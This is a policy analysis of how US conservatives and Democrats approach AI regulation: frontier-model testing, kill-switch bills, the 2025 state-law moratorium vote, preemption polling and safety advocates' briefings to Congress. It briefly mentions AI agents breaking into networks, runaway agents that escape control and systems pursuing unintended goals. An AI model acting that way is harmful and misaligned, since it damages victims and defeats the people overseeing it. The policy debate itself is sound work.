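Even small-government conservatives usually accept that the federal government should protect the country from attack. Members who see powerful models as potential weapons can therefore support government testing without endorsing regulation in general. According to *What Washington Says About AGI*, Rounds talks about dual-use risks, meaning the risks of technology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Thune appears somewhat sympathetic to this view. Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026), in *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*, quoted him saying of frontier models that "guardrails there make sense to me".

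Hawley uses the same argument for his bill with Blumenthal, which would have the Energy Department test AI systems. In Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026), he called the bill "pretty modest" and said that Congress needed to make sure it was "tracking the national security risks, because that's a big one". The tests would cover loss of control as well as deliberate attacks.

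Moran goes beyond testing. His bill with Lieu would require a kill switch in powerful frontier models. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down, Roll Call reported. That is a striking power for a Texas Republican to offer a federal department, but it makes sense if he sees a runaway AI system as an emergency, like an attack under way, rather than as a product to regulate.

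Loss of control also fits into a conservative view of security, because AI agents that break into a hospital's network do much the same damage whether a foreign intelligence service sent them or they acted without anyone's direction. A member of Congress can want the government to detect and stop the attack without accepting any theory about superintelligence.

Conservatives who favour growth worry, with some reason, that a testing office will turn into a licensing agency. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on a Senate draft that combined a duty of care for AI companies with a power to stop releases. Testing for information and blocking a release are different powers, but officials who find a serious danger will want to act on it, and a test that could never lead to action would be of limited use. Security conservatives can answer by limiting the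 power to a few dangers named in the law, though they cannot honestly promise that it will never delay a product.

Another objection is that the government already tests models, so Congress need not act. Hawley answers that he wants to "firm it up so we know that it's going to be done". The current testing depends on the president's orders and the companies' cooperation, so it could end if the president or the companies change their minds. Trump has already reversed himself on AI testing more than once.

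### Work, children and human dignity

Social conservatives and economic populists ask what AI is for, while other conservatives treat it mostly as a race to win, a technology to build or a threat to guard against. Senator Josh Hawley gave the fullest version of the populist and social conservative position in a September 2025 speech, which his office summarises in *Senator Hawley Warns ‘AI Threatens the Working Man’ at NatCon5* (2025).

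Hawley starts from the religious premise that people are "creatures—not gods" and that their limits make them humble, compassionate and free. He believes many technology leaders want to escape those limits and have embraced transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome ageing, death and other features of human biology. He argues that only a few people could ever do so, and that the project therefore implies contempt for everyone else. Because he thinks America rests on the worth and liberty of the common man, he concludes that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist".

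The rest of Hawley's argument is about power and work. He told the conference that every recent innovation from the industry had moved power from users to companies, and that AI would also take power from workers, beginning with the country's 3.5 million truckers. To prevent this, he would let only humans drive cars and trucks, enter into contracts, act as legal agents or advise on critical medical treatment. Companies would have to report each time they replaced a worker with a machine. People could sue over the use of their data, and the government would inspect frontier systems. He would also set strict technical standards to protect children from chatbots.

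Much of this would apply even to an AI system that worked perfectly. A driverless truck that never crashed and always obeyed its owner would still take a trucker's job. Hawley can welcome warnings about loss of control as further evidence against the companies, but his case would still hold if that danger turned out to be small. His case also puts him at odds with the many safety advocates who hope that a controllable superintelligence would cure diseases and lengthen lives, because he could see even that success as part of the threat.

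Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, makes a more ordinary legal argument. In *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from her office, she noted that makers of planes and coffee pots have a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, and called Big Tech "the one exception." She believes this exception has harmed children most. Hers is a conservative answer to the claim that safety rules single AI out, because she is asking AI companies to accept a duty that other businesses already have.

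Outside Congress, the Institute for Family Studies argues for liability when AI harms children and against preemption. *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports the institute's own survey of almost 6,200 people, drawn from six states and a national sample. Respondents read statements without being told who had made them. Among voters, 44% agreed with a passage from Hawley's speech saying that AI works against the working man, and 32% agreed with Andreessen that AI may be the best thing civilisation has created. A larger share, 60%, agreed with a statement by Pope Leo XIV, but he asked only that AI's builders exercise moral judgement, which is hard to oppose. Agreement with Hawley's complaint also doesn't show that voters want a law against driverless trucks.

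Bannon shares Hawley's hostility to the companies. *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* (Barrett, 2026) reports that both men consider unchecked AI dangerous and Washington too slow. In September 2026, Joe Allen, a critic of transhumanism, debated the technology investor Joe Lonsdale in Dallas. Allen called a data centre an "incubator for algorithmic immigrants" who had already "invaded other companies", according to *AI loses a Dallas debate* (Smith, 2026). Comparing AI agents to immigrants could make people who fear open borders fear the agents too, but it is no reason to think the agents will keep escaping.

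Some of the mockery of these ideas comes from the right. A writer in The American Conservative suggested that transhumanism features in so many conference speeches partly because it makes an interesting enemy. The economic objection, that reserving jobs for humans would keep prices higher and block real benefits, is more serious. Cruz says AI could help disabled people live more independently, and a self-driving car might greatly help someone who cannot drive.

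Hawley answers that a good job is "the heart" of a life well lived, so cheaper goods cannot make up for losing it. This is a disagreement about values, which economic data will not settle. But he also predicts that new jobs will not replace the old ones, and he offers little support for this beyond asking whether truckers are supposed to sweep the floors of data centres.

The dispute reached the Senate floor on 30 September 2026, when Cruz single-handedly blocked Blackburn's bill to let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). But Cruz also wrote the Take It Down Act with Klobuchar, and he wants to bar children under 13 from social media. He and Blackburn agree that the law should protect people from some uses of technology and disagree about how far it should go.

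Cruz had unusual power to act on his view. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, calculated that about 37% of the Senate's AI bills in this Congress fell under his committee. He will lose the chair in January, but like any senator, he can still object to a request for unanimous consent.

### Distrust of companies and the state

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of its regulators. Massie thinks AI companies have already captured Congress. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he wrote in the post Newsweek reported. Cruz told Raw Story that the September warnings looked like "rent-seeking by giant companies", meaning an attempt to use government to make profits that competition would not allow. Rick Scott of Florida said that businesses often asked him for regulation when he was governor, which he took to mean "I don't want any competition".

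Conservatives' suspicion that large AI companies support regulation to keep out competitors has a factual basis. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published detailed views within five weeks in summer 2026, and all three wanted frontier AI to be regulated. Large companies can afford compliance staff, and a licence requirement might keep out rivals that can't.

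Whether a rule would favour large companies over start-ups depends on whom it covers. Obernolte and Trahan's original FRONTIER Act put its main duties on large frontier developers, so a start-up would not have had to comply with them. A sceptic could answer that the large companies would still influence how officials interpret the law, and that a growing competitor would eventually have to follow standards its rivals had helped to write. Capture is therefore a good reason to examine who writes and enforces a rule, but a weaker reason to have no rule, since a company with that much influence over Congress can also use it to prevent regulation.

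Conservatives also disagree about the companies' motives. Trump argued in September that strong regulation would bankrupt the companies, which is hard to reconcile with Cruz's view that they want regulation to dominate the market. Neither explanation fits Coxon well, because he gave up his equity in Anthropic before he spoke. Nicastro noted that nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies supported a slowdown. Most of them presumably still had a financial interest in their employers, so their support is weaker evidence than Coxon's resignation. Still, it would be odd for so many to join a plan to exaggerate the dangers of their own product.

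Scott said that insiders with families should not be building something that would kill them. The usual reply, which Fortune attributed to experts, is that a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less careful rivals. Conservatives who reject a unilateral pause because of China apply similar reasoning to countries, so they have some reason to accept it for companies too.

Massie's solution is "a president and cabinet secretaries who will break out of this doom loop". But executives lobby presidents as well as members of Congress, and they reportedly helped persuade Trump to delay and weaken his testing order. Rules that leave officials little discretion, such as a right to sue or a duty to publish test results, might better suit someone with Massie's doubts, though Congress would still have to pass them.

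Conservative distrust of the state on AI is mainly about speech. *The next fight over freedom will run through AI models*, an article in the conservative outlet The Blaze, warns that politicians in Democratic states could use AI rules to "smuggle 'woke' ideology" into powerful models. The strongest form of the argument is that models increasingly answer people's questions, so whoever defines a safe answer gains influence over what people read and think. Cruz made free speech the second of five parts in his AI framework, after growth. The same fear can also lead towards regulation, as it does in the Blaze article, which calls for constitutional limits on AI systems that will shape thought and speech.

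Supporters of testing can reply that a model's ability to break into a power company's network has nothing to do with any political slant in its answers. Congress could restrict government tests to such abilities and forbid officials to grade the opinions a model expresses. Conservatives who remember "fairness" appearing on the AI Safety Institute's agenda will expect any agency to expand its mission. That concern is reasonable and supports a narrow law with firm limits, but it does not weaken the evidence that models can carry out cyberattacks.

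Nicastro objected to another form of suspicion, writing that Trump's allies were trying out effective altruism as an "internal boogeyman" they could blame for all doubts about unrestrained AI. Knowing who funded a claim helps in judging how far to trust the person making it, but it can't establish whether AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Which safety arguments fit each position

Each position leaves its holders room to accept some safety arguments without changing their basic beliefs.

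| Position | Can accept | Must reject |
|---|---|---|
| Growth and limited government | Liability for proven harm; narrow rules for disasters that no court could put right | Approval before release for products in general |
| Rivalry with China | Chip controls, lab security and short tests; a halt that verifiably binds China | Slowing down alone |
| National security | Tests for cyber and biological dangers; ways to stop runaway agents | Leaving companies to judge their own models; a halt that only rivals ignore |
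| Social conservatism and populism | Warnings about children, jobs, concentrated power and extinction | The claim that AI is acceptable once its makers can control it |
| Distrust of companies and the state | A right to sue, public test results, protection for whistleblowers | Standards written by industry; official power over what models say |

In every row, narrow tests for dangerous capabilities are the closest to acceptable, provided that the law limits them and someone other than the companies runs them. But a member who accepts such tests in principle can still object to the cost, agency or timing of any bill, and a small-government conservative who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely may not see why the government should test at all.

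The same evidence can also lead conservatives to opposite conclusions. A prediction that AI will soon do most human work alarms Hawley, but someone focused on growth may expect an enormous rise in output, and someone focused on China sees a more urgent need to win. When a chief executive asks for regulation, a security conservative may treat it as testimony from someone who has seen the systems, while Scott sees it as a request for protection from competitors.

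### How Democrats divide

Democrats are divided along similar lines, though in different proportions. Sanders wants to stop the most advanced development, while Trahan, Whitesides and Cantwell want to regulate it. Others put competition first. In *Congress Shouldn’t Stop AI Innovation* (2026), published by his office, Representative Sam Liccardo of California urged his fellow Democrats to resist Sanders's proposal to halt data-centre construction. "Slowing innovation will ensure that China writes the rules for the next century," he wrote. His argument resembles Barr's and Cruz's, though he also wants Democrats to address the jobs that automation destroys.

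On work, some Democrats sound close to Hawley. Chellie Pingree of Maine reached a similar position without his theology, telling NOTUS that constituents who lost their jobs would ask what she was doing for them, and that being pro-business would not be much of an answer.

The parties differ most in what they conclude from distrust of AI companies. Cantwell responds to industry influence by demanding strong federal standards and independent testing. Massie is also suspicious of the industry, but he thinks it has too much influence over Congress for those measures to work. He expects the companies to write a new law themselves, so a Democrat seeking votes like his would have to persuade him that the law would constrain them.

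## Why did Republicans split over blocking state AI laws?

Republicans in Congress split in 2025 because blocking state AI laws forced them to choose between two principles that many of them hold, leaving power with the states and sparing a growing industry from regulation. Party leaders wanted to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. A smaller group of Republicans, backed by most of the party's governors, refused to give up state protections while Congress had no replacement. Many of them also distrusted the companies that would benefit. The fight is the clearest recorded test of conservative views on AI because it ended in a Senate vote, but it tested views on who should regulate AI more than on how dangerous it is.

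### From a ban to a condition on broadband money

House Republicans put the state-law moratorium into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's package of tax and spending cuts, in May 2025. Under the first version, "no state or political subdivision may enforce any law or regulation" on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years, according to IAPP's *House Commerce Committee floats 10-year moratorium on state-level AI enforcement*. (IAPP is an association of privacy professionals.)

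The drafters then limited the clause to AI in interstate commerce and exempted state laws that carry criminal penalties. Obernolte said states could also keep using general laws against fraud and deception, as long as those laws did not single out AI. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried to remove the clause, but the Rules Committee stopped her. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. That vote is weak evidence of support for the moratorium, because Republicans who wanted the bill's tax cuts had to vote for the moratorium too.

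The Senate's Byrd rule requires every part of a reconciliation bill to relate directly to the budget. A plain ban on enforcing state AI laws would probably have broken that rule, so Cruz tied the ban to federal spending. Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) reports that his version added $500 million to BEAD, a $42.45 billion federal broadband programme, and required states to comply with the moratorium to receive funding. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan adviser on the chamber's rules, accepted this version.

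Cruz's solution created a new problem because it was unclear how much money states could lose. In a memo dated 26 June, Arnold and Bullock (2025) concluded that a court would most likely read the condition as covering all $42.45 billion, not just the new money. Cruz's committee called the programme optional and said that only the $500 million was at stake. Senate Democrats announced that the parliamentarian had reopened her review and ruled that the text had to make this limit plain (Axios, *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause*, 2025). But Arnold and Bullock thought their concerns still applied to the text as it stood on 30 June, the day before the vote. Senators with no strong opinion on AI now had to consider whether their states might lose money for rural internet.

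### The deal that lasted a day

Republican senators Blackburn, Hawley, Paul and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin were especially firm opponents of the clause. Blackburn set out her objections in a letter to Thune, which Hawley also signed, according to the Texas Tribune (2025). Hawley had been planning since early June to draft an amendment with Democrats to remove the clause.

Over the last weekend of June, Cruz negotiated a compromise with Blackburn. It cut the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted some state laws, including those on child safety and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent. But a state law kept its exemption only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A technology company could have argued that a child-safety law requiring age checks imposed such a burden, and a court would then have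 had to decide whether the law was still exempt.

In a letter, 130 organisations pointed out this weakness. Cruz would not remove the wording, and IAPP's *A view from DC* reported that Blackburn abandoned the deal less than 24 hours after making it. In a statement published in full in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025), she said that the provision could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She then joined Cantwell in proposing an amendment to strike the whole clause.

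The Senate voted on the amendment after 4 a.m. on 1 July, and every senator except Tillis supported it, including Cruz. Trump signed the bill on 4 July without the moratorium.

### Why 99 to 1 overstates the agreement

*State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) calls the vote a "clear rejection" of the federal effort. The clause was clearly defeated, but many of the Republicans who voted against it had probably been willing to pass it a day earlier.

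Republicans held 53 Senate seats. If all 47 senators on the Democratic side voted to strike the moratorium, they would have needed four Republicans to be sure of winning. With three, the vote would have tied, and an amendment fails on a tie unless the vice president votes for it. On the night the deal collapsed, a reporter counted three likely Republican opponents, though the Texas Tribune had already named four. Mike Davis, a conservative activist campaigning against the moratorium, said there were more than three and that resistance was spreading.

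Once the leaders expected to lose, they had little reason to make Republicans reveal which side they were on. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reports that Cruz suggested a voice vote, which would not have recorded how each senator voted, but Blackburn asked for a recorded vote. Cruz also acknowledged that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter", according to The Hill, as cited in *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*.

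Neil Chilson, a technology policy analyst, said that the leadership had wanted a unanimous vote to reunite Republicans before the vote on the whole bill, and to signal that the tally did not reflect the real count. He called the result "a really close win" for the moratorium's opponents. Mowshowitz (2025), in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, quoted this account and believed it, although he disagrees with Chilson on much else. Mowshowitz writes about AI and worries mainly about catastrophic risk, so he had good reason to prefer the view that the moratorium lost in a landslide.

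Tillis's vote is also a poor guide because, according to Mowshowitz, he was voting against all amendments on principle. Therefore, somewhere between about four and 52 Republican senators really opposed the moratorium, and the roll call cannot narrow that range much.

### What the Republican opponents objected to

The governors objected on grounds of federalism, the division of power between Washington and the states. Seventeen Republican governors asked Thune and Johnson to remove the clause, Fox News reported. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, led the group and afterwards credited Blackburn with "leading the charge" for states' rights. Republican attorneys general and state legislators also opposed the moratorium. A governor can believe that her state should be able to decide without having any view on whether AI is dangerous.

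Blackburn's argument depended more on Congress's record. She told the Senate that it had failed to pass laws on online privacy and deepfakes, and that the states had passed them instead. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) quotes her as saying that states were "protecting children in the virtual space" as well as entertainers, podcasters and authors. Tennessee's country music industry had championed the ELVIS Act, so for her the moratorium threatened a particular law that constituents valued.

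Concern about child safety led people with no stake in federalism to oppose the moratorium. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who says a chatbot pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself, wrote that it would give companies permission to market dangerous products "with no rules and no accountability". An article published by Fox News argued that the House text might reach well beyond chatbots, because its definition of "automated decision systems" could cover the software that chooses videos on TikTok. The moratorium could then have blocked laws in at least 12 states that require age checks or parental consent for minors on social media.

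Distrust of large technology companies was probably the main reason conservative activists opposed the moratorium. On Bannon's show, Davis urged viewers to call their senators and reject an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists". Many conservatives believe that social media companies suppressed their speech during the COVID pandemic and around elections, and they did not want to help the same industry. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who first proposed the moratorium, told the Associated Press that this animosity was "the differentiating factor" (*How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban*, 2025).

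Trump also left Republicans unusually free to disagree. Lutnick and Sacks publicly supported the moratorium, but Trump never said anything specific about it, according to Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025). Davis said he had texted Trump advising him to stay neutral. Cruz told the Senate that Trump had privately called the five-year compromise "a terrific agreement", but the deal had already collapsed by then, so the remark did little to signal a party position. Blackburn and Hawley could therefore oppose the clause without openly defying the president.

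### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption have a better argument than their defeat suggests, and they usually start with the cost of compliance. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* counted nearly 100 state AI laws in force in mid-2025 and nearly 1,000 more pending. Altman told Cruz at a hearing that it was very hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, the American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, said that doing so on "a paper-thin budget" had become a complete barrier to entry. Obernolte argued that the moratorium would help small firms most, because large companies can hire lawyers for every state. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft also backed the moratorium and would benefit from it, but the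 problem can still be real for their smaller competitors.

Another argument for blocking state laws is that the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate interstate commerce. A company trains a model once and sells it across the country. If California sets rules for training, the company will probably follow them everywhere, and California's legislature will in effect have made policy for Texans, who cannot vote in its elections. The Club for Growth, a conservative group, complained about California and Colorado in particular. Ryan Fournier, the chairman of Students for Trump, said such states could hand China the lead in AI.

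This argument is stronger for rules about how companies build frontier models than for rules about how people use AI locally. If Colorado restricts the software that its landlords use to screen tenants, a landlord in Texas can ignore the restriction. The moratorium covered both kinds of rule. Eric Lucero, a Republican legislator in Minnesota, also pointed out that many other industries already cope with different state and local regulations.

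Mowshowitz asked why Congress could not wait until state laws caused real trouble before overriding them. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing existing laws, so Congress evidently did not need to act before a state law passed. Obernolte argued against waiting by pointing to the failure of federal privacy legislation, saying that state legislatures with their own privacy laws "feel a creative ownership over their frameworks" and had resisted a national one. If he is right, waiting makes a federal AI law harder to pass, because each new state law adds people who will defend it.

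The weak point in the case for the moratorium was the lack of a federal law. Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce told a House subcommittee that Europe would never let its member states regulate AI by themselves. But the European Union has a single set of rules because it wrote a long and binding AI Act, whereas the moratorium would have removed state rules on the expectation that national ones would follow. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, defended the delay as a compromise that "prioritizes getting regulation right over getting it fast". The moratorium might also have removed the industry's main reason to accept any federal law, because companies would already have had the relief from state rules that they wanted.

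### The defence bill and the president's order

Republican leaders tried again that autumn. On 17 November 2025, news broke that House leaders were considering adding preemption to the annual defence bill, and Trump endorsed the effort on social media the next day, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a Center for American Progress report (Alvarez, 2025). Scalise was among the effort's main promoters in the House. Trump's endorsement gave Republicans the public signal he had withheld in the summer.

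The defence bill became law in December without preemption. This outcome is weaker evidence of Republican opinion than the July vote, because neither chamber voted on the proposal separately. The defence bill also needed 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats could have blocked the addition even if every Republican had wanted it. The Congressional Progressive Caucus had already publicly opposed the plan.

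Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. The order also put some of the states' remaining broadband money at risk, much as Cruz's clause had done. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one relied on lawsuits and funding. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, has contested every federal move towards preemption since then and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

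The order also directed Sacks and the White House science adviser to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework to Congress. In the proposal, released in March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state laws that put undue burdens on AI and to stop states from regulating how companies develop models. States would have kept their general laws on subjects such as fraud and child protection. The proposal was therefore narrower than the 2025 moratorium and met some of Blackburn's objections. But the White House opposed creating a new federal AI regulator, and the proposal contained little about dangerous models for members who wanted strong federal rules in exchange for giving up state ones.

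Blackburn wrote her own national framework. Its full title includes a promise to end "Regulatory Interstate Chaos", which is close to what Cruz's allies had said about the state patchwork. This was consistent with her position in 2025, when she said that states must keep their laws until Congress passed "federally preemptive legislation" to protect children and privacy. Her complaint was therefore that Cruz wanted to override state laws before those protections were in place.

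Later attempts also paired preemption with federal rules. Obernolte and Trahan did this in June 2026 with their three-year override, though Trahan's revision would leave stronger state laws in force. Congress had not passed a general override by early December, and once Democrats take over in January, Republicans who want one will have to offer them more.

### What the polls on preemption found

Most of the polling on preemption that opponents cite comes from the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns against preemption. The institute sponsored three voter surveys in 2025, with 1,000 respondents in June, 2,000 in September and 1,000 in November. Toscano and Stone say all three found "overwhelming bipartisan opposition".

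| Survey | Sample | The question at issue | Result the institute reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1,000 | The moratorium on state AI regulation | 3 to 1 against |
| September 2025 | 2,000 | Whether Congress should put children's safety measures ahead of laws to advance the AI industry, such as preemption | 9 to 1 for putting children first |
| November 2025 | 1,000 | Preemption in the defence bill | 3 to 1 against |

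These ratios leave out people who had no opinion, who may be numerous on a subject as technical as preemption, and do not separate Republicans from Democrats. The September question is the least informative about preemption because it made respondents choose between the industry and children's safety. Someone who would accept a national law that protected children would still have chosen children's safety.

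Toscano and Stone tried to word the questions more neutrally in the institute's larger survey, published in January 2026. They found that 62% of voters wanted states to be able to make their own rules for how businesses and households use AI, a clear majority but far short of nine to one. This fits the Capitol Pulse finding that most congressional aides in both parties preferred a mix of federal and state rules.

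In an experiment within the same survey, each respondent learned that a Democratic or Republican candidate in their district held one position on AI, chosen at random, and said whether it made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. One position was support for preemption, meaning laws that limit state AI regulation. Toscano and Stone found that in the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, Republican candidates who took this position lost support among voters of both parties. Republican voters nationally were close to neutral, and those in Democratic states favoured Republican candidates who supported preemption.

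The random assignment makes it likely that the position itself caused the difference. But voters rarely learn just one fact about a candidate, and Toscano and Stone warn against taking people's predictions about their own votes too literally. The pattern still helps to explain the party's split. Blocking state AI laws would have overridden laws written by Republicans in Tennessee and by Democrats in California. Republicans in either state could describe their position as a matter of principle, but many voters' views seem to depend on which party runs their state.

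### Safety or federalism?

Mowshowitz noticed that the moratorium's opponents almost never mentioned catastrophic AI risk. He thought fear of it might have influenced some of them privately, but he found that the podcaster Joe Rogan was almost the only one to express it publicly. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Georgia congresswoman, came fairly close. She wrote that nobody could know what AI would be able to do within a decade, and that restricting the states was "potentially dangerous". Safety advocates could agree with this argument for caution, but it does not depend on any view about loss of control.

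In September 2026, Tillis took catastrophic risk more seriously than Paul, the reverse of what their positions in the 2025 moratorium fight suggested. Tillis, the only senator who had voted to keep the moratorium, openly disagreed with Trump's dismissal of the danger. Paul, an early opponent of the moratorium, blocked Kennedy's kill-switch bill. Hawley opposed the moratorium and also wants mandatory tests of frontier models, so the two positions are compatible, but holding one does not lead a senator to the other.

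Enough Republicans valued existing protections for children and artists to defeat their own leaders, the White House's AI adviser and several of the world's richest companies. They wanted to keep laws that states had already passed, and they did not have to agree on why. Davis opposed an amnesty for Big Tech, Sanders defended her powers as governor and Blackburn protected Nashville's singers. A federal safety law would need such people to agree on a text, an agency and a set of duties, and some would see the new agency as the same kind of federal intrusion they had just defeated.

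Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas who had asked Cruz to drop the moratorium, described a possible basis for agreement. She wanted limited federal legislation with "clear guardrails" on national security and interstate commerce, with states free to address harms to their own residents. Under this division, federal law could cover testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities, and states could regulate chatbots that talk to children. Cruz and the industry would still object to 50 sets of chatbot rules, but Republicans could support federal safety testing without giving up the position that won in July 2025.

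## What have advocates learned from briefing congressional offices?

The campaign against the state-law moratorium succeeded while hardly mentioning catastrophic AI risk. Meanwhile, advocates worried about that risk have been briefing congressional offices one at a time. They report that members and aides know little about AI but are more willing to listen than the advocates expected. They disagree about whether to adapt the message for conservatives. These accounts are weak evidence that the briefings persuade anyone, because nearly all come from the people who held the meetings, and they identify almost no action that a member of Congress took afterwards.

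### Early meetings with staff

Akash Wasil had about 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023, while working for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. He describes them in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a LessWrong dialogue between him, under the username Orpheus, and another user, hath.

Few people had briefed congressional offices on AI risk before Wasil. He first consulted between 10 and 20 people who worked on AI governance, and the vast majority of those he asked had never spoken to congressional staff. One prominent figure told him not to go. He emailed technology policy aides he did not know, and many replied. Most had no firm opinion and were grateful to anyone who would explain what a large language model was, though he had expected them to say that extinction sounded like science fiction. Some already worried about something like Skynet,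 the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films.

Many aides seemed concerned about extinction and were glad that someone else was thinking about it, but did not plan to work on it themselves or expect their member to. About 10% of the offices were considering introducing a bill or playing a central part in someone else's. Wasil counted roughly four aides who cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help advance legislation. He thought finding them was probably most of what the trip achieved.

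Wasil had also played down loss of control, the danger that many safety advocates fear most. He included it in a longer list of threats and rarely made it his main point, which he later regretted. The friendly reception he describes was therefore partly a response to a broader warning about global security.

Aides often asked whether he had draft legislation. He had a paper of more than 20 pages on licensing frontier models and concluded that he should have brought a short bill and a one-page summary. In a later review of the post, he wrote that advocates no longer needed to convince Washington that AI mattered for national security. He wanted them to bring proposed text and explain specific dangers, especially AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend. He also thought some advocates were too sure they knew what Republicans or Democrats believed, given how divided each party was.

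Congress's openness in 2023 is weak evidence of its attitudes in late 2026, and Wasil himself warned that the subject might become partisan. The lack of basic knowledge lasted longer. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, quotes a Washington advocate who writes as Mass_Driver. In December 2024, Mass_Driver surprised at least five offices by telling them that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. In February 2025, the advocate met a representative who did not know that people cannot simply read how a language model works.

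### Safety as a source of American strength

AE Studio's staff spent the months before the 2024 election pitching AI safety to Republicans. They spoke to representatives of the House AI task force, senior congressional aides and think-tank researchers, though *Making a conservative case for alignment* does not give the number of meetings.

AE Studio's staff began their briefings by explaining that developers do not fully understand what happens inside their own models. They also explained scaling laws, the fairly regular improvement of AI systems as developers use more data and computing power. They wrote that these explanations consistently led to "oh shit, this seems like a big deal" moments. They then gave examples of poor security at the leading AI companies and raised China's theft of American technology, which made the problem feel urgent.

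The staff made specific requests last because they found that policymakers needed time to absorb the implications. Once they had, policymakers started to suggest remedies themselves, such as more money for the AI Safety Institute and preparation for AGI at the Pentagon. Wasil recommended a different order, but the two are compatible, because an advocate can explain the technology first and still have a bill ready when an aide asks for one.

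AE Studio recommended alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, rather than restrictions on AI. Its staff argued that such systems would also be more useful, so paying for the research would strengthen America's technological lead. They proposed a public-private programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project and said that lawmakers were receptive. They also called preventing AI from disempowering humanity conservative in the most basic sense, because it would preserve the institutions and values that conservatives want to keep.

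AE Studio developed the argument in early 2025, after Vance's speech in Paris. Its *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* lists ten research papers in which methods associated with safety also improved performance. The most familiar example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. Researchers developed the method to make models less toxic and dangerous, and companies adopted it mainly because it made chatbots better. AE Studio suggested grants and preferential government contracts for companies that use the best alignment methods. It also wanted data centres on federal land to reserve some computing power for alignment research.

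This pitch is attractive to Republicans who want growth or a lead over China, because they would have to give up very little. But a method that improves today's chatbots may not keep a much more capable system under control, and AE Studio acknowledges that its leading example has serious shortcomings. The case for public money is also strongest for research that won't be profitable soon, since companies already have a reason to fund the rest. That research may improve safety without improving competitiveness, at least for a while.

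AE Studio had a financial interest too, because it does the kind of neglected alignment research it wanted the government to fund. Its staff disclosed this and said they had hesitated to ask until others advised them to be more direct.

AE Studio credited much of its success to who was speaking, and wanted more "genuine conservatives (not just people who are kinda pretending to be)" to brief lawmakers. Such people are scarce. Fewer than 2% of the effective altruists and alignment researchers in the company's own survey called themselves conservative. The advice is plausible, but AE Studio's meetings can't show whether it is right, because the same people delivered the same pitch each time. The messenger, the China argument or the technical explanation could have made the difference. Neither of the company's posts names a bill, letter or vote that followed.

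### Superintelligence as a threat to faith and family

Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor and a conservative, made a much harsher case in September 2025, in a talk at the National Conservatism Conference, not in a congressional briefing. Hawley also spoke at the conference, and about 1,200 people had registered, including many Trump administration staff. Miller posted the text on LessWrong as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (geoffreymiller, 2025).

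He argued that superintelligence would ruin five things that national conservatives value: survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He covered extinction first, but fairly briefly because he had found that many people thought it too speculative or distant to worry about. Most of the talk described what would happen if the AI industry got everything it wanted.

He said superintelligent tutors would let AI companies choose the next generation's values. Machines would take every existing job and then any new ones, because they would learn faster than people could retrain, and families would live on welfare for as long as the companies were willing to pay for it. He also said that young people used to artificial partners would no longer find human ones attractive enough to marry, and that developers with no religion of their own were building a false god.

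Miller called for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, backed by strict regulation and treaties. He answered the objection that China would build it anyway by saying that the US and China were racing off a cliff. He also wanted society to stigmatise developers as "betrayers of our species, traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith".

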